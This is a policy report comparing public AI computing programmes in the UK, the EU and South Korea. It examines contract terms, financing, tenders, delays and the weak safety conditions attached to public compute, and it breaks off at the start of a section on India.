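Most of these terms concern security, legality and fair use. The body of the contract does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or to report the results of such tests. The duty to publish could even work against safety, because a researcher who built a model with dangerous abilities would have to weigh the reasons to withhold it against a contract that favours openness. This hardly matters for most AIRR projects because the awards are small, but it would matter more on a machine 20 times the size.

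Bristol can halt any program to protect the system, other users' work or its own legitimate interests. It can also close the account of a user whose work poses a security risk to the system "or any third party", and it would probably rely on that wording to stop a dangerous AI project. Its liability to users is generally capped at £1,000, so a mistaken halt would cost it little in court.

The ban on commercial use can hardly apply to the start-ups. Cosine is using its public support to develop a coding model, which it is shaping with banks and defence companies and clearly hopes to sell. The start-ups must be working under separate arrangements, so the public can learn little from the published terms about the users most likely to put a new model on the market.

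The export-control clause also limits how independent the UK can be. Hazell's case for sovereign AI rests on an episode in June 2026, when a US order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two strongest models and the company switched them off for every customer worldwide. A British model trained in Bristol would be safer from such an order, but Isambard-AI runs on American chips and its users have to follow American export rules.

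### AI Growth Zones and Stargate UK

DSIT always expected public machines to supply only a small part of the UK's AI computing. It forecast that the country would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data-centre capacity by 2030. Private companies are to build it, mostly with their own money, and the government helps them mainly through AI Growth Zones, which are areas designated for large data centres. Developers there get help with planning and grid connections, and relief on energy costs from 2027, according to Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs*. TechRadar's *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* reports that local councils can keep all the extra business rates (the local property tax on companies). DSIT wanted each zone to be able to serve at least 500 megawatts of demand by 2030, and at least one to serve more than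 a gigawatt.

The government had named five AI Growth Zones by early 2026, and says in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* review that they are "already unlocking billions of pounds of private investment". But in April the zones at Culham in Oxfordshire and in North Wales still had no private investment partner. Lanarkshire in Scotland has secured £300 million of investment and a new Dell base, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). A month after that announcement, the Scottish Parliament backed a de facto moratorium on the largest data centres.

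The North East zone shows that headline investment figures can be less firm than they appear. The government said the zone could attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that DSIT, answering a freedom of information request from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, described this as an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. The region had also given ten large data centres planning permission six months before it became a zone. EuropeanPowell is a critic of the policy and advised on the group's report, but the description of the £20 billion comes from DSIT.

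That zone was also meant to house part of Stargate UK. OpenAI announced the project in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, with the chipmaker Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale. OpenAI would explore renting up to 8,000 Nvidia chips from Nscale in early 2026, and possibly 31,000 later, nearly six times as many as Isambard-AI has. The project was based on a memorandum of understanding with the government, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

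OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, before taking any of the chips. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Its regulatory concerns included copyright, as the government had recently withdrawn a proposal to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out.

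These reasons are real but probably incomplete. British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI signed up, and relief for the zones was on its way. Apart from the copyright plan, the change was in OpenAI's own position, as Bloomberg reported that it was cutting back its spending plans before a stock-market listing. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports the newspaper's later finding that OpenAI had not visited a key site before announcing the project, which suggests the commitment was weak from the start. In October OpenAI was still "exploring" the project.

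Another flagship project from the same visit has lost its main customer. Microsoft recently ended its contract for a £2 billion Nscale data centre at Loughton in Essex, which was to hold 23,040 Nvidia chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). Microsoft gave no reason. Grid officials had reportedly told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s, although the centre was due to open in 2027.

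In both cases the public lost little money because the companies were to pay for the computing, but this also meant the government had no contract to enforce when the companies changed their minds. Private pledges like these are even less certain than announced public funding, because no parliament or court can hold a company to a statement of interest.

The government is now trying to get more in return for its help. Its autumn 2026 Budget introduced a Data Centre Covenant, under which developers promise substantial local investment, local jobs and low use of water and power in exchange for faster grid connections, according to ITPro's *National Grid plans massive new substation to support Teesside data center plans*. Developers badly want fast grid access, so the covenant gives ministers more bargaining power than a memorandum did. So far ministers have used that power to answer local opposition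 to data centres, and none of the reported conditions concerns the AI models that companies will train or run in them.

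## The EU's AI gigafactories: buying computing time before the centres exist

The EU wants to sign contracts for computing time at up to seven AI gigafactories before anyone has built them. By early December 2026 it had not yet chosen any builders. In Britain, by contrast, ministers had no contract to enforce when OpenAI and Microsoft backed away from their projects there.

The buyer is the EuroHPC JU (European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking), in which the EU, participating countries and private partners pool money for supercomputers. By July 2026 it had 12 supercomputers and was setting up 19 "AI factories", according to *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), a summary of EuroHPC's figures by the German business site Mittelstand Cafe. AI factories are public supercomputing centres that also help start-ups, smaller companies and researchers use the machines. In November 2026 some of the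 19 were running and others were still under construction, according to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology (Diário de Notícias, *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*). The most powerful machine is JUPITER in Germany. EU governments considered such machines suitable mainly for training middle-range models, and defined a gigafactory as a centre with at least three to four times as many advanced chips.

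### What the EU pays for

Under Regulation 2026/150, a consortium of companies, which may also include public bodies, raises the money, builds the centre and runs it. The Council of the European Union allowed the EU to help in two ways. The EU can buy computing time in advance, as described earlier, for up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, or it can pay for up to 17% of the equipment and own that part for at least five years. In both cases, participating countries must contribute at least as much as the EU.

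EuroHPC chose to buy computing time. In draft slides from 2025, it had proposed grants of up to 35% of the equipment's cost, with a purchase as one alternative. The purchase's two shares of 17% come to almost the same total, but it shifts much of the risk to the consortium. A grant would have helped to pay for construction. Under the purchase, public funders pay nothing until the centre has passed a technical audit and opened, which must happen within 18 months of signing. They then pay in instalments over five years. The consortium has to raise the entire cost of construction, with only the signed contract to reassure lenders.

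The 17% limit applies to the value of the hours, not their number. National negotiators settled this wording in late 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) explains that the wording accounts for the running costs that public users create, to avoid putting an extra burden on the consortium. In practice, a payment equal to 17% of the equipment's cost buys well under 17% of the machine's time.

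The EU and the countries each receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. The EU's share is free for public bodies, for companies doing research under certain EU programmes, and for small and growing companies working on their own innovations. EuroHPC's governing board can set special rules for strategic and security projects. It can also give free time to European projects that build open frontier models and are chosen through an EU-wide competition.

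Most of these users will get more than access to chips. The purchase covers three layers of service: direct access to the hardware, managed tools for developing models, and finished AI services such as ready-to-use models. Finished services get 40% of the public time in the first contract at the large centres and 50% at the medium ones.

### The tender of July 2026

Eighteen member states joined EuroHPC in the tender by signing a joint purchasing agreement. The list published by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform includes France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, but not the Netherlands, Belgium or Austria. A centre is eligible only if its host country has committed money in writing. If a higher-ranked project uses up a country's money, lower-ranked projects in that country cannot win.

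EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the seven projects into two sizes and each project into two phases:

| Per project | Medium (up to four projects) | Large (up to three projects) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum chips, Phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU money, Phase 1 (firm) | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum chips, Phase 2 (total) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU money, Phase 2 (not firm) | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
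| Power for computing, Phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |

Across all seven projects, the EU contributes €1 billion for Phase 1 and up to €4 billion for Phase 2. If the countries offer more than the EU does, EuroHPC scales back their contributions, unless they buy the extra computing time within the EU's state aid limits. In practice, this caps the public purchase at 34% of the equipment's cost.

EuroHPC counts chips in "H100 equivalents", after an Nvidia chip launched in 2022, and scores newer chips by how much faster they are. A chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system counts as 7.26. A large centre could therefore reach its 100,000 with about 13,800 actual chips, and a medium one could open with about 3,400, fewer than Isambard-AI has in Bristol. Counting performance is the sensible way to compare bids, but reading "100,000 advanced chips" as 100,000 of the latest chips overestimates the centre's computing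 power about sevenfold.

Because of the phases, a medium project will open at roughly the size of JUPITER, an AI factory that EuroHPC estimates at about 24,000 H100 equivalents. Gigafactories are meant to be much larger, and the project reaches that scale only in Phase 2, which has no firm funding.

Evaluators first mark each bid for technical quality (40%), impact on Europe (20%) and financial soundness (40%). That mark makes up half of the final score, with a quarter for the centre's size and services and a quarter for the price of public computing time. The experience requirements are low. Among other things, bidders must have built at least one data centre of 5 megawatts or more in the past three years. Five megawatts is a thirtieth of the capacity that a large centre must reach.

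Ownership rules are stricter:

- A company under EU control must lead each consortium and have real decision-making power.
- The centre must be in an EU country, and staff of the lead company or the host must run its core systems from inside the EU.
- Other members may come from outside the EU, including from any country in the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies that includes the United States.
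- Consortia may not subcontract core technical work or data processing to companies based outside the EU.
- Bidders should plan to have European-controlled software running within four years of opening. European chips are welcome but optional.

### A centre that costs €4.5 billion

EuroHPC expects each centre to cost at least €4–5 billion. Suppose one costs €4.5 billion, of which €3 billion is for computing equipment and the rest is for land, buildings and power supply. The EU may buy computing time worth 17% of the €3 billion, or €510 million. This is just above the €500 million ceiling for medium projects, so we treat the centre as a large project. The countries match the EU's sum.

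| | Amount | Share of equipment | Share of whole centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU purchase | €510 million | 17% | 11% |
| Countries' purchase | €510 million | 17% | 11% |
| All public purchases | €1.02 billion | 34% | 23% |
| Firm part (Phase 1 only) | €400 million | 13% | 9% |

The amount of guaranteed public money depends on how much the consortium spends in Phase 1, because the 17% limit on the EU's contribution applies to each phase. If the consortium first installs 40% of the equipment, worth €1.2 billion, the limit is €204 million and the EU pays its full €200 million. With the countries' share, the consortium receives €80 million a year for five years. If it built the whole €1.5 billion site at the start but installed only this equipment, it would have spent €2.7 billion with €400 million of guaranteed public income.

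The public would get less than 34% of the computing time. On Isambard-AI, electricity and staff over five to six years add about 50% to the cost of the machine and its building. At that ratio, the example centre would cost about €6.75 billion to build and run for five years, and €1.02 billion would buy about 15% of its time at cost. The real share could be a little higher or lower, because the consortium will want a profit and EuroHPC expects a large discount for buying in bulk.

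The example also assumes high costs. If the centre had only the minimum 100,000 H100 equivalents, each would cost €45,000 including its share of the building, which is close to what Isambard-AI cost per chip in 2024. Newer chips should deliver the same performance for much less. A consortium with €3 billion to spend on equipment would probably install far more than the minimum. One that built only the minimum would spend far less and, since the cap depends on spending, would also receive less public money.

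A large project can receive its full €1 billion from the EU only if it buys about €5.9 billion of computing equipment, which is more than EuroHPC's estimate for an entire centre. If all seven projects were like the example, the EU could spend about €3.5 billion, and matching money would bring the total to around €7 billion. Reaching the advertised €10 billion of public money would require considerably more expensive centres.

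An advance purchase also fixes the price early. Bidders quote prices that hold for the whole contract, and EuroHPC will apply an index of inflation and computing prices only to later contracts, including those for Phase 2. If computing power per euro keeps improving by 30% a year, the rate estimated above for the Edinburgh machine, the same performance will cost about a third as much by the fifth year as in the first, but the public will still be paying the original price. If chips become scarcer, the fixed price protects the public. The EU deliberately accepts the risk of overpaying because a price that followed the market would give lenders much less assurance.

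### Why the deadline keeps moving

The Commission originally planned three to five centres with 100,000 chips each, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). The timetable has slipped several times since then:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 2025 | EuroHPC collects 76 expressions of interest and plans to open the official call by the end of the year |
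| January 2026 | The Council adopts the regulation that the call needs |
| 30 July 2026 | The tender opens, with bids due on 12 November |
| October 2026 | EuroHPC moves the deadline to 3 December |
| 5 November 2026 | Medium projects get until 4 February 2027 |
| After 9 November 2026 | Large projects get until 30 December |

El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports the most recent extension of the call, which it attributes to bidders needing more time. The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027 and expects construction to begin that year.

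The early delay was mostly legal, because EuroHPC had no power to support gigafactories until the regulation passed. The Commission proposed it in July 2025, and the Council adopted it six months later, after rewriting the purchasing rules. The tender opened six months after that.

EuroHPC had received no bids at the time of the October extension, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is very weak evidence of low interest, because the deadline was still three weeks away and companies preparing an application of up to 300 pages have little reason to submit early. The bids received by 30 December will be a better measure. By contrast, two South Korean tenders for a national AI centre failed outright.

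EuroHPC said the extension for medium projects gave member states time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Yet the regulation requires countries to commit the money before the call opens. The 18 countries had presumably promised something when they signed the joint agreement, but by November some evidently still lacked parliamentary approval, so part of the "firm" national money was, in this report's terms, still only announced.

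Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the delay was very regrettable. She said that member states had asked for it and that she hoped projects could start within a year, as ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports. She added that the plan now included smaller gigafactories, which brought in countries that had to find the money for the first time. So part of the delay comes from spreading the centres more widely.

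The earliest realistic date for a full-size centre is around the start of 2029, because the EU cannot award Phase 2 money before 2028 and consortia then have up to 12 months to expand. If the performance of leading machines kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as it did until 2025, a centre with 100,000 H100 equivalents would have a little over 1% of the leading machine's performance by then. Bidders can offer more, and large projects earn extra points for capacity up to 200,000. Even so, the EU is unlikely to get a machine that competes with the largest American ones.

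### Will there be enough customers?

In the example, public buyers take about 15% of the computing time. The consortium has to earn the other €5.7 billion from paying customers over five years, or more than €1.1 billion a year. If it sold only half of the remaining time, it would fall nearly €2.9 billion short, almost three times the value of the public purchase. The EU's contract reduces the investment's risk, but most of the risk remains.

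Virkkunen has responded to doubts about interest by saying that the Commission expected four or five proposals and received 77, for 60 locations. This is good evidence that companies and regions want to build gigafactories, but much weaker evidence that European businesses will pay to use them, because the proposals were non-binding and came from groups that wanted to build the centres.

EuroHPC is clearly aware of the problem. It gives financial soundness as much weight as technical quality when judging bids, and independent financial experts will check each business plan. Bidders must show evidence of customers, such as letters of intent.

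e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that České Radiokomunikace, a Czech bidder, is already building a data centre near Prague and will open it even if it loses the EU competition. This is some evidence of commercial demand, but it raises the question of what public money would add there. Advance purchases are most useful for projects that lenders would otherwise refuse, yet the scoring system gives high marks to projects with strong private finance. The EU may therefore end up buying time mainly at centres that would have existed anyway. It would still get the computing time, and perhaps a larger centre, but it could not fairly claim credit for all the private investment.

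### American customers and American chips

The easiest way to fill a new centre is to rent much of it to one large cloud company, and the largest such companies are American. In March 2026 the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) urged EuroHPC to exclude any consortium dominated or controlled by non-European cloud providers.

The tender met this request only in part. An American company cannot lead a consortium, but it can join one. It can also be an "anchor customer", EuroHPC's term for a large buyer that commits early. Anchor customers may run their own part of the centre, and the services they sell from it are exempt from the general rules on European control and on keeping data in the EU. The minimum requirements do not limit how much of the centre an anchor customer can take. In the example, up to 85% of a centre built to strengthen Europe's independence could serve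 the customers of an American cloud company.

EuroHPC reasons that cloud companies can help a centre open on time and cover its costs in the early years, but consortia must show how they will widen their customer base to European users over time. The compromise is defensible, because a centre without customers would not make Europe independent either. But the incentive to widen the base is modest, because the criterion for European added value, which includes strategic autonomy, is worth only about 6 of the 100 points in the final score. Other criteria touch on the same subject, and a bid that falls below the minimum mark is rejected, but a bidder with a rich American tenant could still easily make up the lost points on finance.

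The hardware will also be mostly American, as Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* on the day the tender opened. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain chips, and presents this as part of the EU's trade deal with the United States. The letters should make delivery more likely, but they do not reduce Washington's influence through its export rules, and no European company makes alternative chips at this scale.

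### Training models or running them

The gigafactories were first meant for training the largest AI models, and the 2026 regulation still justifies their size by the needs of the next generation of frontier models. Training such a model takes tens of thousands of chips working together on one site for weeks or months, whereas running a finished model for many users can be split among smaller sites. The EU originally planned three to five centres of 100,000 chips each. It now plans seven that start with 25,000 or 40,000, which moves the programme towards running models.

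Users of the public share who want to train a very large model need many chips at once, but the contract terms only require the consortium to provide them "on a best-efforts basis", by agreement and around its commercial customers' work. If the public paid for 15% of a centre with 40,000 H100 equivalents, its average share would be 6,000 of them, about as many chips as Isambard-AI has. That would be very useful to universities and start-ups, but it would not be enough to train a model that competes with the leading companies' models unless other customers gave up some of their chips.

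The regulation covers centres that can handle a model's whole life, from development to large-scale use, so the mix of training and use is at least consistent with the law. It probably also suits demand better, since public administrations and small companies mostly want to use AI, and few organisations in Europe could make good use of 100,000 chips for training. But the Commission still presents the programme partly as a way to build European frontier models, which the mix serves less well. The free computing time for open frontier models is the clearest route to that goal, but it comes out of the same EU share.

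### Money from a budget nobody has approved

Four fifths of the EU's planned spending depends on its next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034. EuroHPC says it can award that money only after the EU adopts the budget and its funding programmes, sets up a successor to EuroHPC, takes a financing decision and makes the funds available. Several of these steps depend on governments that disagree about the size of the budget.

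EuroHPC tells bidders to assume a further €400 million from the EU for medium projects and €800 million for large ones, matched by the countries involved, although this money is not guaranteed. Bidders must present a binding plan to reach full size. The 12-month deadline to expand starts only when the extra funds are available, so the consortium doesn't have to expand at its own expense. But if the next EU budget is smaller, Europe could be left with several gigafactories that are only large AI factories.

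EuroHPC defends the arrangement mainly on grounds of speed. A single tender for both phases avoids a second competition when the money arrives, and winners can plan their sites for the final size. The argument is reasonable, and few governments can commit money beyond their current budget. Under this arrangement, though, a cautious lender will count only the first phase. e15 reports that the Commission has already cut the planned public support from €20 billion to €10 billion, so bidders have some reason to doubt that the second phase will be funded.

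### Security terms and safety terms

The gigafactory rules go further on security than existing law. Each centre must screen everyone who asks for access, including the customers of any cloud company that rents part of it. A public governance body of the Commission and the countries that pay must approve in advance any access deal with a non-EU organisation that might threaten the EU's strategic interests or security. It must also approve major changes in ownership, finance or purpose. Centres that take on sensitive work, such as defence research, need extra protection.

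The safety terms are much less extensive. Consortia must comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which would apply to them anyway. The Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but a consortium that only rents out chips does not share these duties. Neither the regulation nor the tender's minimum requirements and award criteria oblige customers to show that their models are safe before or during training.

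Bidders can earn points by offering tools that block harmful outputs and help users check that they comply with the AI Act. These tools count as finished AI services, a category worth about 6 of the 100 points in the final score. The same 6 points also cover services such as ready-to-use models and search tools. The safety and compliance tools protect only the customers who choose to use them, so a company training its own model on rented chips could ignore them.

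The screening rules do not fill this gap, because they concern who the user is and where it comes from. A European company training a dangerous model would need no special approval. The governance body can monitor the types of users and suggest better screening, but the regulation leaves day-to-day management to the consortium and does not mention a power to halt work on the machine. The contracts with the winners could add such a power. EU service contracts usually let the buyer suspend or end the service, but that would affect only the computing time the public had bought, about 15% in the example.

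The rules for free frontier models raise a more serious version of the problem in Bristol's terms. The regulation requires projects that win this computing time to make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. This is a good way to spread the benefits of public money, but once a developer has published a model's files, nobody can recall them. The regulation doesn't require models to pass a safety test before release, so the developer's duties under the AI Act are the main protection.

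The two phases already let the EU release its money in stages. Consortia get Phase 2 contracts only if they have met their obligations, and the expanded centre must pass a technical audit. These checks concern delivery and performance. If the EU wanted to add a safety requirement, the start of Phase 2 would be a good time, because the EU would still be holding up to four fifths of its money.

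## South Korea's National AI Computing Center: two failed tenders and a redesign

South Korea planned to build its main public AI centre by taking a share in the company that would run it. It held three tenders for partners in 2025, and the first two closed without any bids.

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for the project, judged in its February 2025 plan, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (과학기술정보통신부, 2025), that the country had far too little computing power to develop high-performance models and that its AI models were at least a year behind American ones. The centre was to cost 2.5 trillion won (about $1.8 billion) and reach at least 1 exaFLOPS. The target probably refers to 64-bit arithmetic, because about 260 of Isambard-AI's chips could reach it at the lower precision used for AI.

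### The first design

The ministry wanted a special purpose company, meaning a firm that exists for one project, to build and run the centre somewhere outside the Seoul area. The main terms were these:

- The state would own 51% of the company and private partners 49%.
- The state would invest at most 200 billion won. The private partners would invest about the same and find the rest of the money, partly through loans from state banks.
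- If the company closed down, the private partners would have to buy the state's shares and pay interest on top.
- Korean-made AI chips would make up as much as 50% of the centre's chips by 2030.

More than 100 companies came to the government's briefing, including Naver and Kakao, the two big Korean internet companies, and the three mobile carriers, according to Financial News (2026). None had bid when the tender closed on 30 May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications*. The ministry reopened the tender on identical terms on 2 June and had again received no bids when it closed on 13 June.

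The companies complained mostly about the terms of the tender. An industry insider quoted in Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* objected that the private side had to give joint guarantees or accept liability for damages in a project that was unlikely to make much profit. Some observers thought the companies were only waiting for the presidential election in early June. Repeating the tender unchanged made some sense if so, but the second tender failed after the vote.

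### How each term moved risk to the companies

The buy-back duty was the most unusual term. Suppose the state and the companies each invest 200 billion won and, for simplicity, each own half. After five years they close the company, sell its assets and repay its debts. They would normally split whatever is left, but the buy-back duty lets the state instead demand its 200 billion won back with interest, which comes to 232 billion won at an illustrative 3% a year.

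| Left after debts (billion won) | Companies' gain or loss, no buy-back | Companies' gain or loss, with buy-back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | +200 | +200 |
| 400 | 0 | −32 |
| 100 | −150 | −332 |
| 0 | −200 | −432 |

Under the buy-back, the companies could lose more than twice what they invested, whereas shareholders can normally lose only their investment. The state would take half of any large gain and none of the losses. If the joint venture had an even chance of doubling its money or losing it all, the companies would lose 116 billion won on average with the buy-back and break even without it. With the buy-back, they would need about a 68% chance of success to break even.

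Accounts differ on when the duty applied. Asia Business Daily reported that it applied when the company closed, while BizHankook reported that the state could demand it at any time. BizHankook's version would have been worse for the companies, because the state could have withdrawn at the first sign of trouble.

The state's 51% stake would have let it outvote the companies on prices and on who got computing time, even though the companies were to raise most of the money. The companies also worried that the government could classify the centre as a public institution and supervise it more closely.

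The chip requirement put the centre's income at risk because most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, and customers may not want to adapt it. If half the chips were Korean and customers rented all the Nvidia chips but only half the Korean ones, a quarter of the centre's chips would earn nothing. A stronger chip industry would benefit the whole country, but the centre's owners would bear the cost.

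The size of the loans made this worse, because the shareholders would have put in 400 billion won and the company would have had to borrow the other 2.1 trillion, or 84% of the cost. If the guarantees the insider described covered those loans, the companies could have lost far more than the table shows.

### The September 2025 terms

The ministry opened a third tender on 8 September 2025 and dropped most of these terms. The main sources for the changes below are Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* and the May 2026 contracts.

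| | First design | Revised design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public stake | 51% | Below 30% (29% in the final contracts) |
| Public investment in shares | Up to 200 billion won | 116 billion won |
| Private investment in shares | About 200 billion won | 284 billion won |
| Buy-back of the state's shares | Required, with interest | Dropped |
| Korean chips | Up to 50% by 2030 | No quota; bidders propose their own plan |
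| Prices and services | Open to a public majority's vote | The operator decides |

The companies invested about 40% more than they would have under the terms they had refused. This suggests that they objected less to the size of the investment than to the risk of losing more than they had put in.

Some protection for public money remained, in a milder form. Two state banks, Korea Development Bank and Industrial Bank of Korea, were to hold preferred shares, which are normally paid before ordinary shares. If the whole public stake had first claim and 100 billion won were left at the end, the companies would lose their entire 284 billion won but no more.

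The government also offered policy loans of up to 2.5 trillion won and promised to use the centre for its own AI projects. A higher tax credit, 15–25% instead of 1–10%, may be worth more than the public shares. If 2 trillion won of the spending qualified at 15%, the credit would be worth 300 billion won, though the company can use it only once it owes tax. Work on that tax change had started before the first tender failed, so the change alone was not enough to attract a bidder.

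Even the new terms drew only one bid, from a consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company. Its other members included Naver Cloud, Kakao, the telecoms company KT, Samsung Electronics and the construction company Samsung C&T. Without competing bids, it is hard to tell whether the ministry conceded more than it needed to.

### Haenam

The consortium chose Solaseado, a planned business city in Haenam county at the south-western tip of the country, where there is plenty of land and renewable energy. The county handled the permits within a month.

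| Step | Plan of April 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tender closes | May 2025 | 21 October 2025, at the third attempt |
| Joint company founded | October 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Work starts | November 2025 | 3 August 2026 |
| Centre opens | By 2027 | Due in 2028 |

*국가 AI역량 강화방안 후속조치 (요약)* (2025), a government summary, gives the planned dates. The company was founded eight months late. The failed tenders account for about five months of the delay, and the rest came while the sole bid went through a technical review, a financial review and approval by a state investment fund. 머니투데이's *'AI 고속도로 심장부' 국가AI컴퓨팅센터, 삼성SDS가 맡는다* (2026) dates the contracts to 11 May 2026.

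Samsung SDS is the largest shareholder in the joint company, KOACC. KOACC is building a two-storey centre with 40 megawatts of power and a target of 15,000 AI chips, nearly three times as many as Isambard-AI has. Full operation depends on a new nearby substation, which the state power company expects to finish in April 2028. *‘대한민국 AI 심장’ 땅끝 해남서 뛴다* (서, 2026) gives the second half of 2028 for full operation, which leaves only a few months to spare. KOACC plans to start a limited service in 2027, using some chips installed in an existing Samsung SDS data centre.

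When construction began, officials had not settled which chips the centre would use, how many of them would be Korean, or what share of the centre would serve public users. 머니투데이's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026) reports that the consortium had based its bid on Nvidia's B200, but officials said they would choose the best available product nearer the time, which is sensible given how fast chips improve. Officials also called the figure of 15,000 GPUs a target.

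A ministry official quoted by 한 (2026), in *국가AI컴퓨팅센터 GPU, B200 확정 아냐…최신 AI 반도체 도입*, described 50,000 chips as the total for all the government's programmes, including the centre's 15,000. Local reports, such as Herald Business' *National AI computing center to break ground in Haenam on Monday*, often say instead that the centre alone will grow to 50,000 chips by 2030. The site's power supply supports the official's account, since the planned doubling to 80 megawatts would be enough for only about 30,000 chips at the current ratio.

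### The chips the government bought

While the tenders were failing, the government was buying GPUs. It spent about 1.46 trillion won from a supplementary budget on 13,000 of them, according to the OECD, or some 112 million won each. After a month of bidding, assessments and site inspections, it chose three cloud companies to run them. NHN Cloud got 7,656, and Naver Cloud and Kakao share the rest. The April 2025 summary had presented the purchase as a way to start the national centre early, but the chips went to the companies.

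Naver and Kakao had both attended the briefing for the first tender but had not bid. They were willing to run public compute when the state paid for the chips. The state spent almost 13 times as much on this purchase as it invested in KOACC's shares.

The government divides computing time mainly by programme. The clearest figures are for the 3,766 GPUs that it planned to use immediately in 2025, before the purchased ones arrived:

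| Use | GPUs |
| --- | --- |
| Project to build a world-class Korean language model | 2,000 |
| General support for high-performance computing | 1,150 |
| AI data centre in the city of Gwangju | 416 |
| AI research | 200 |

Over half of the chips went to a single national project, and only about 5% to the dedicated research programme. Some of the other programmes probably serve researchers too, but the split strongly favours building one competitive model over spreading the chips among many users. The research programme has continued, with Samsung SDS supplying it with Nvidia's H100 and newer B300 chips from July 2026 to March 2027, according to 이 (2026), *삼성SDS, 국가 AI 연구 지원 서비스 개시...'B300' GPU 제공*.

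The government also has its own supercomputer, Hangang, the sixth national supercomputer, which has 8,496 GPUs and belongs to a state research institute in Daejeon. It has been in trial operation since September 2026 and opens officially on 14 December, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's sixth national supercomputer, Hangang, begins running*. That is about six months later than planned, but well before Haenam. Hangang's GPUs, the 13,000 purchased GPUs and Haenam's 15,000 add up to about 36,500, so the government still needs about 13,500 more by 2030.

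### What the state gave up

The state lost its majority, leaving public investors with 29%. Under Korean company law, shareholders need more than a third of the votes to block the biggest decisions, such as changing the company's articles or selling the whole business. The public stake falls just short of that, and preferred shares often carry no vote. The shareholders' agreement may give the public investors extra rights, and the regional government, a member of the consortium, may side with them. But the private shareholders can decide ordinary matters such as prices and customers.

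The bigger loss in practice is that the state has no fixed share of the computing time. Under the EU's tender, public hours depend on how much the public pays, and the contract will specify them before the centre opens. In Haenam, KOACC and the ministry will negotiate the public share once the centre exists. A KOACC manager promised that government and public demand would come first, and the company plans vouchers and discounts for start-ups, small firms and universities. These intentions are probably sincere, but they may weaken if commercial customers offer more for the same chips.

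Kim (2026), in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?*, argues that the decisive issue is what authority the public keeps after the money is spent. That is a fair test, and on shares alone Haenam does poorly. Kim's claim that the state is financing AI on a scale private capital could not sustain alone is less convincing for data centres. The Samsung group plans 17 trillion won of AI data centres at Solaseado, including the national one (한, 2026, *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 ‘AI 수도’ 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공*). Samsung SDS has also started building its own 60-megawatt centre in Gumi, 50% larger than the first stage at Haenam (Nam, 2026, *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*).

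Market conditions had improved a great deal since the failed tenders. 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공* reports that the science minister, Bae Kyunghoon, said at the groundbreaking in Haenam that early worries about the profitability of AI data centres had completely reversed. The redesign may therefore not be the only reason the project found a partner. The ministry also offered its concessions when its bargaining position was weak, and could probably have asked for a guaranteed share of computing time a year later.

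The deal still looks reasonable for the price. At the price per chip the government paid in its own purchase, 116 billion won would have bought about 1,000 GPUs. Instead, the money helped start a centre with 15,000, though the state controls few of them directly. But if state banks lend KOACC most of the 2.1 trillion won it still needs, the public will carry much more risk as a lender than as a shareholder. If the centre failed soon after opening and its assets sold for half of what they cost, lenders would recover 1.25 trillion won and lose about 850 billion, more than seven times the public stake in the company.

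That exposure also gives the state some of its best remaining influence, because lenders can attach conditions before they pay out. The government has also promised to be a large customer, which lets it ask for conditions too. The conditions reported so far concern location, energy, prices and Korean chips, and none covers the risks of the models that customers will train in Haenam.

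## India's subsidised GPU-hours

Indian cloud companies buy their own chips and rent them out at a price set by tender, and the government pays part of the bill for each user it approves. Chinese cities hand out compute vouchers on a similar principle. South Korea requires less of its cloud companies, because the government bought chips for them to run.

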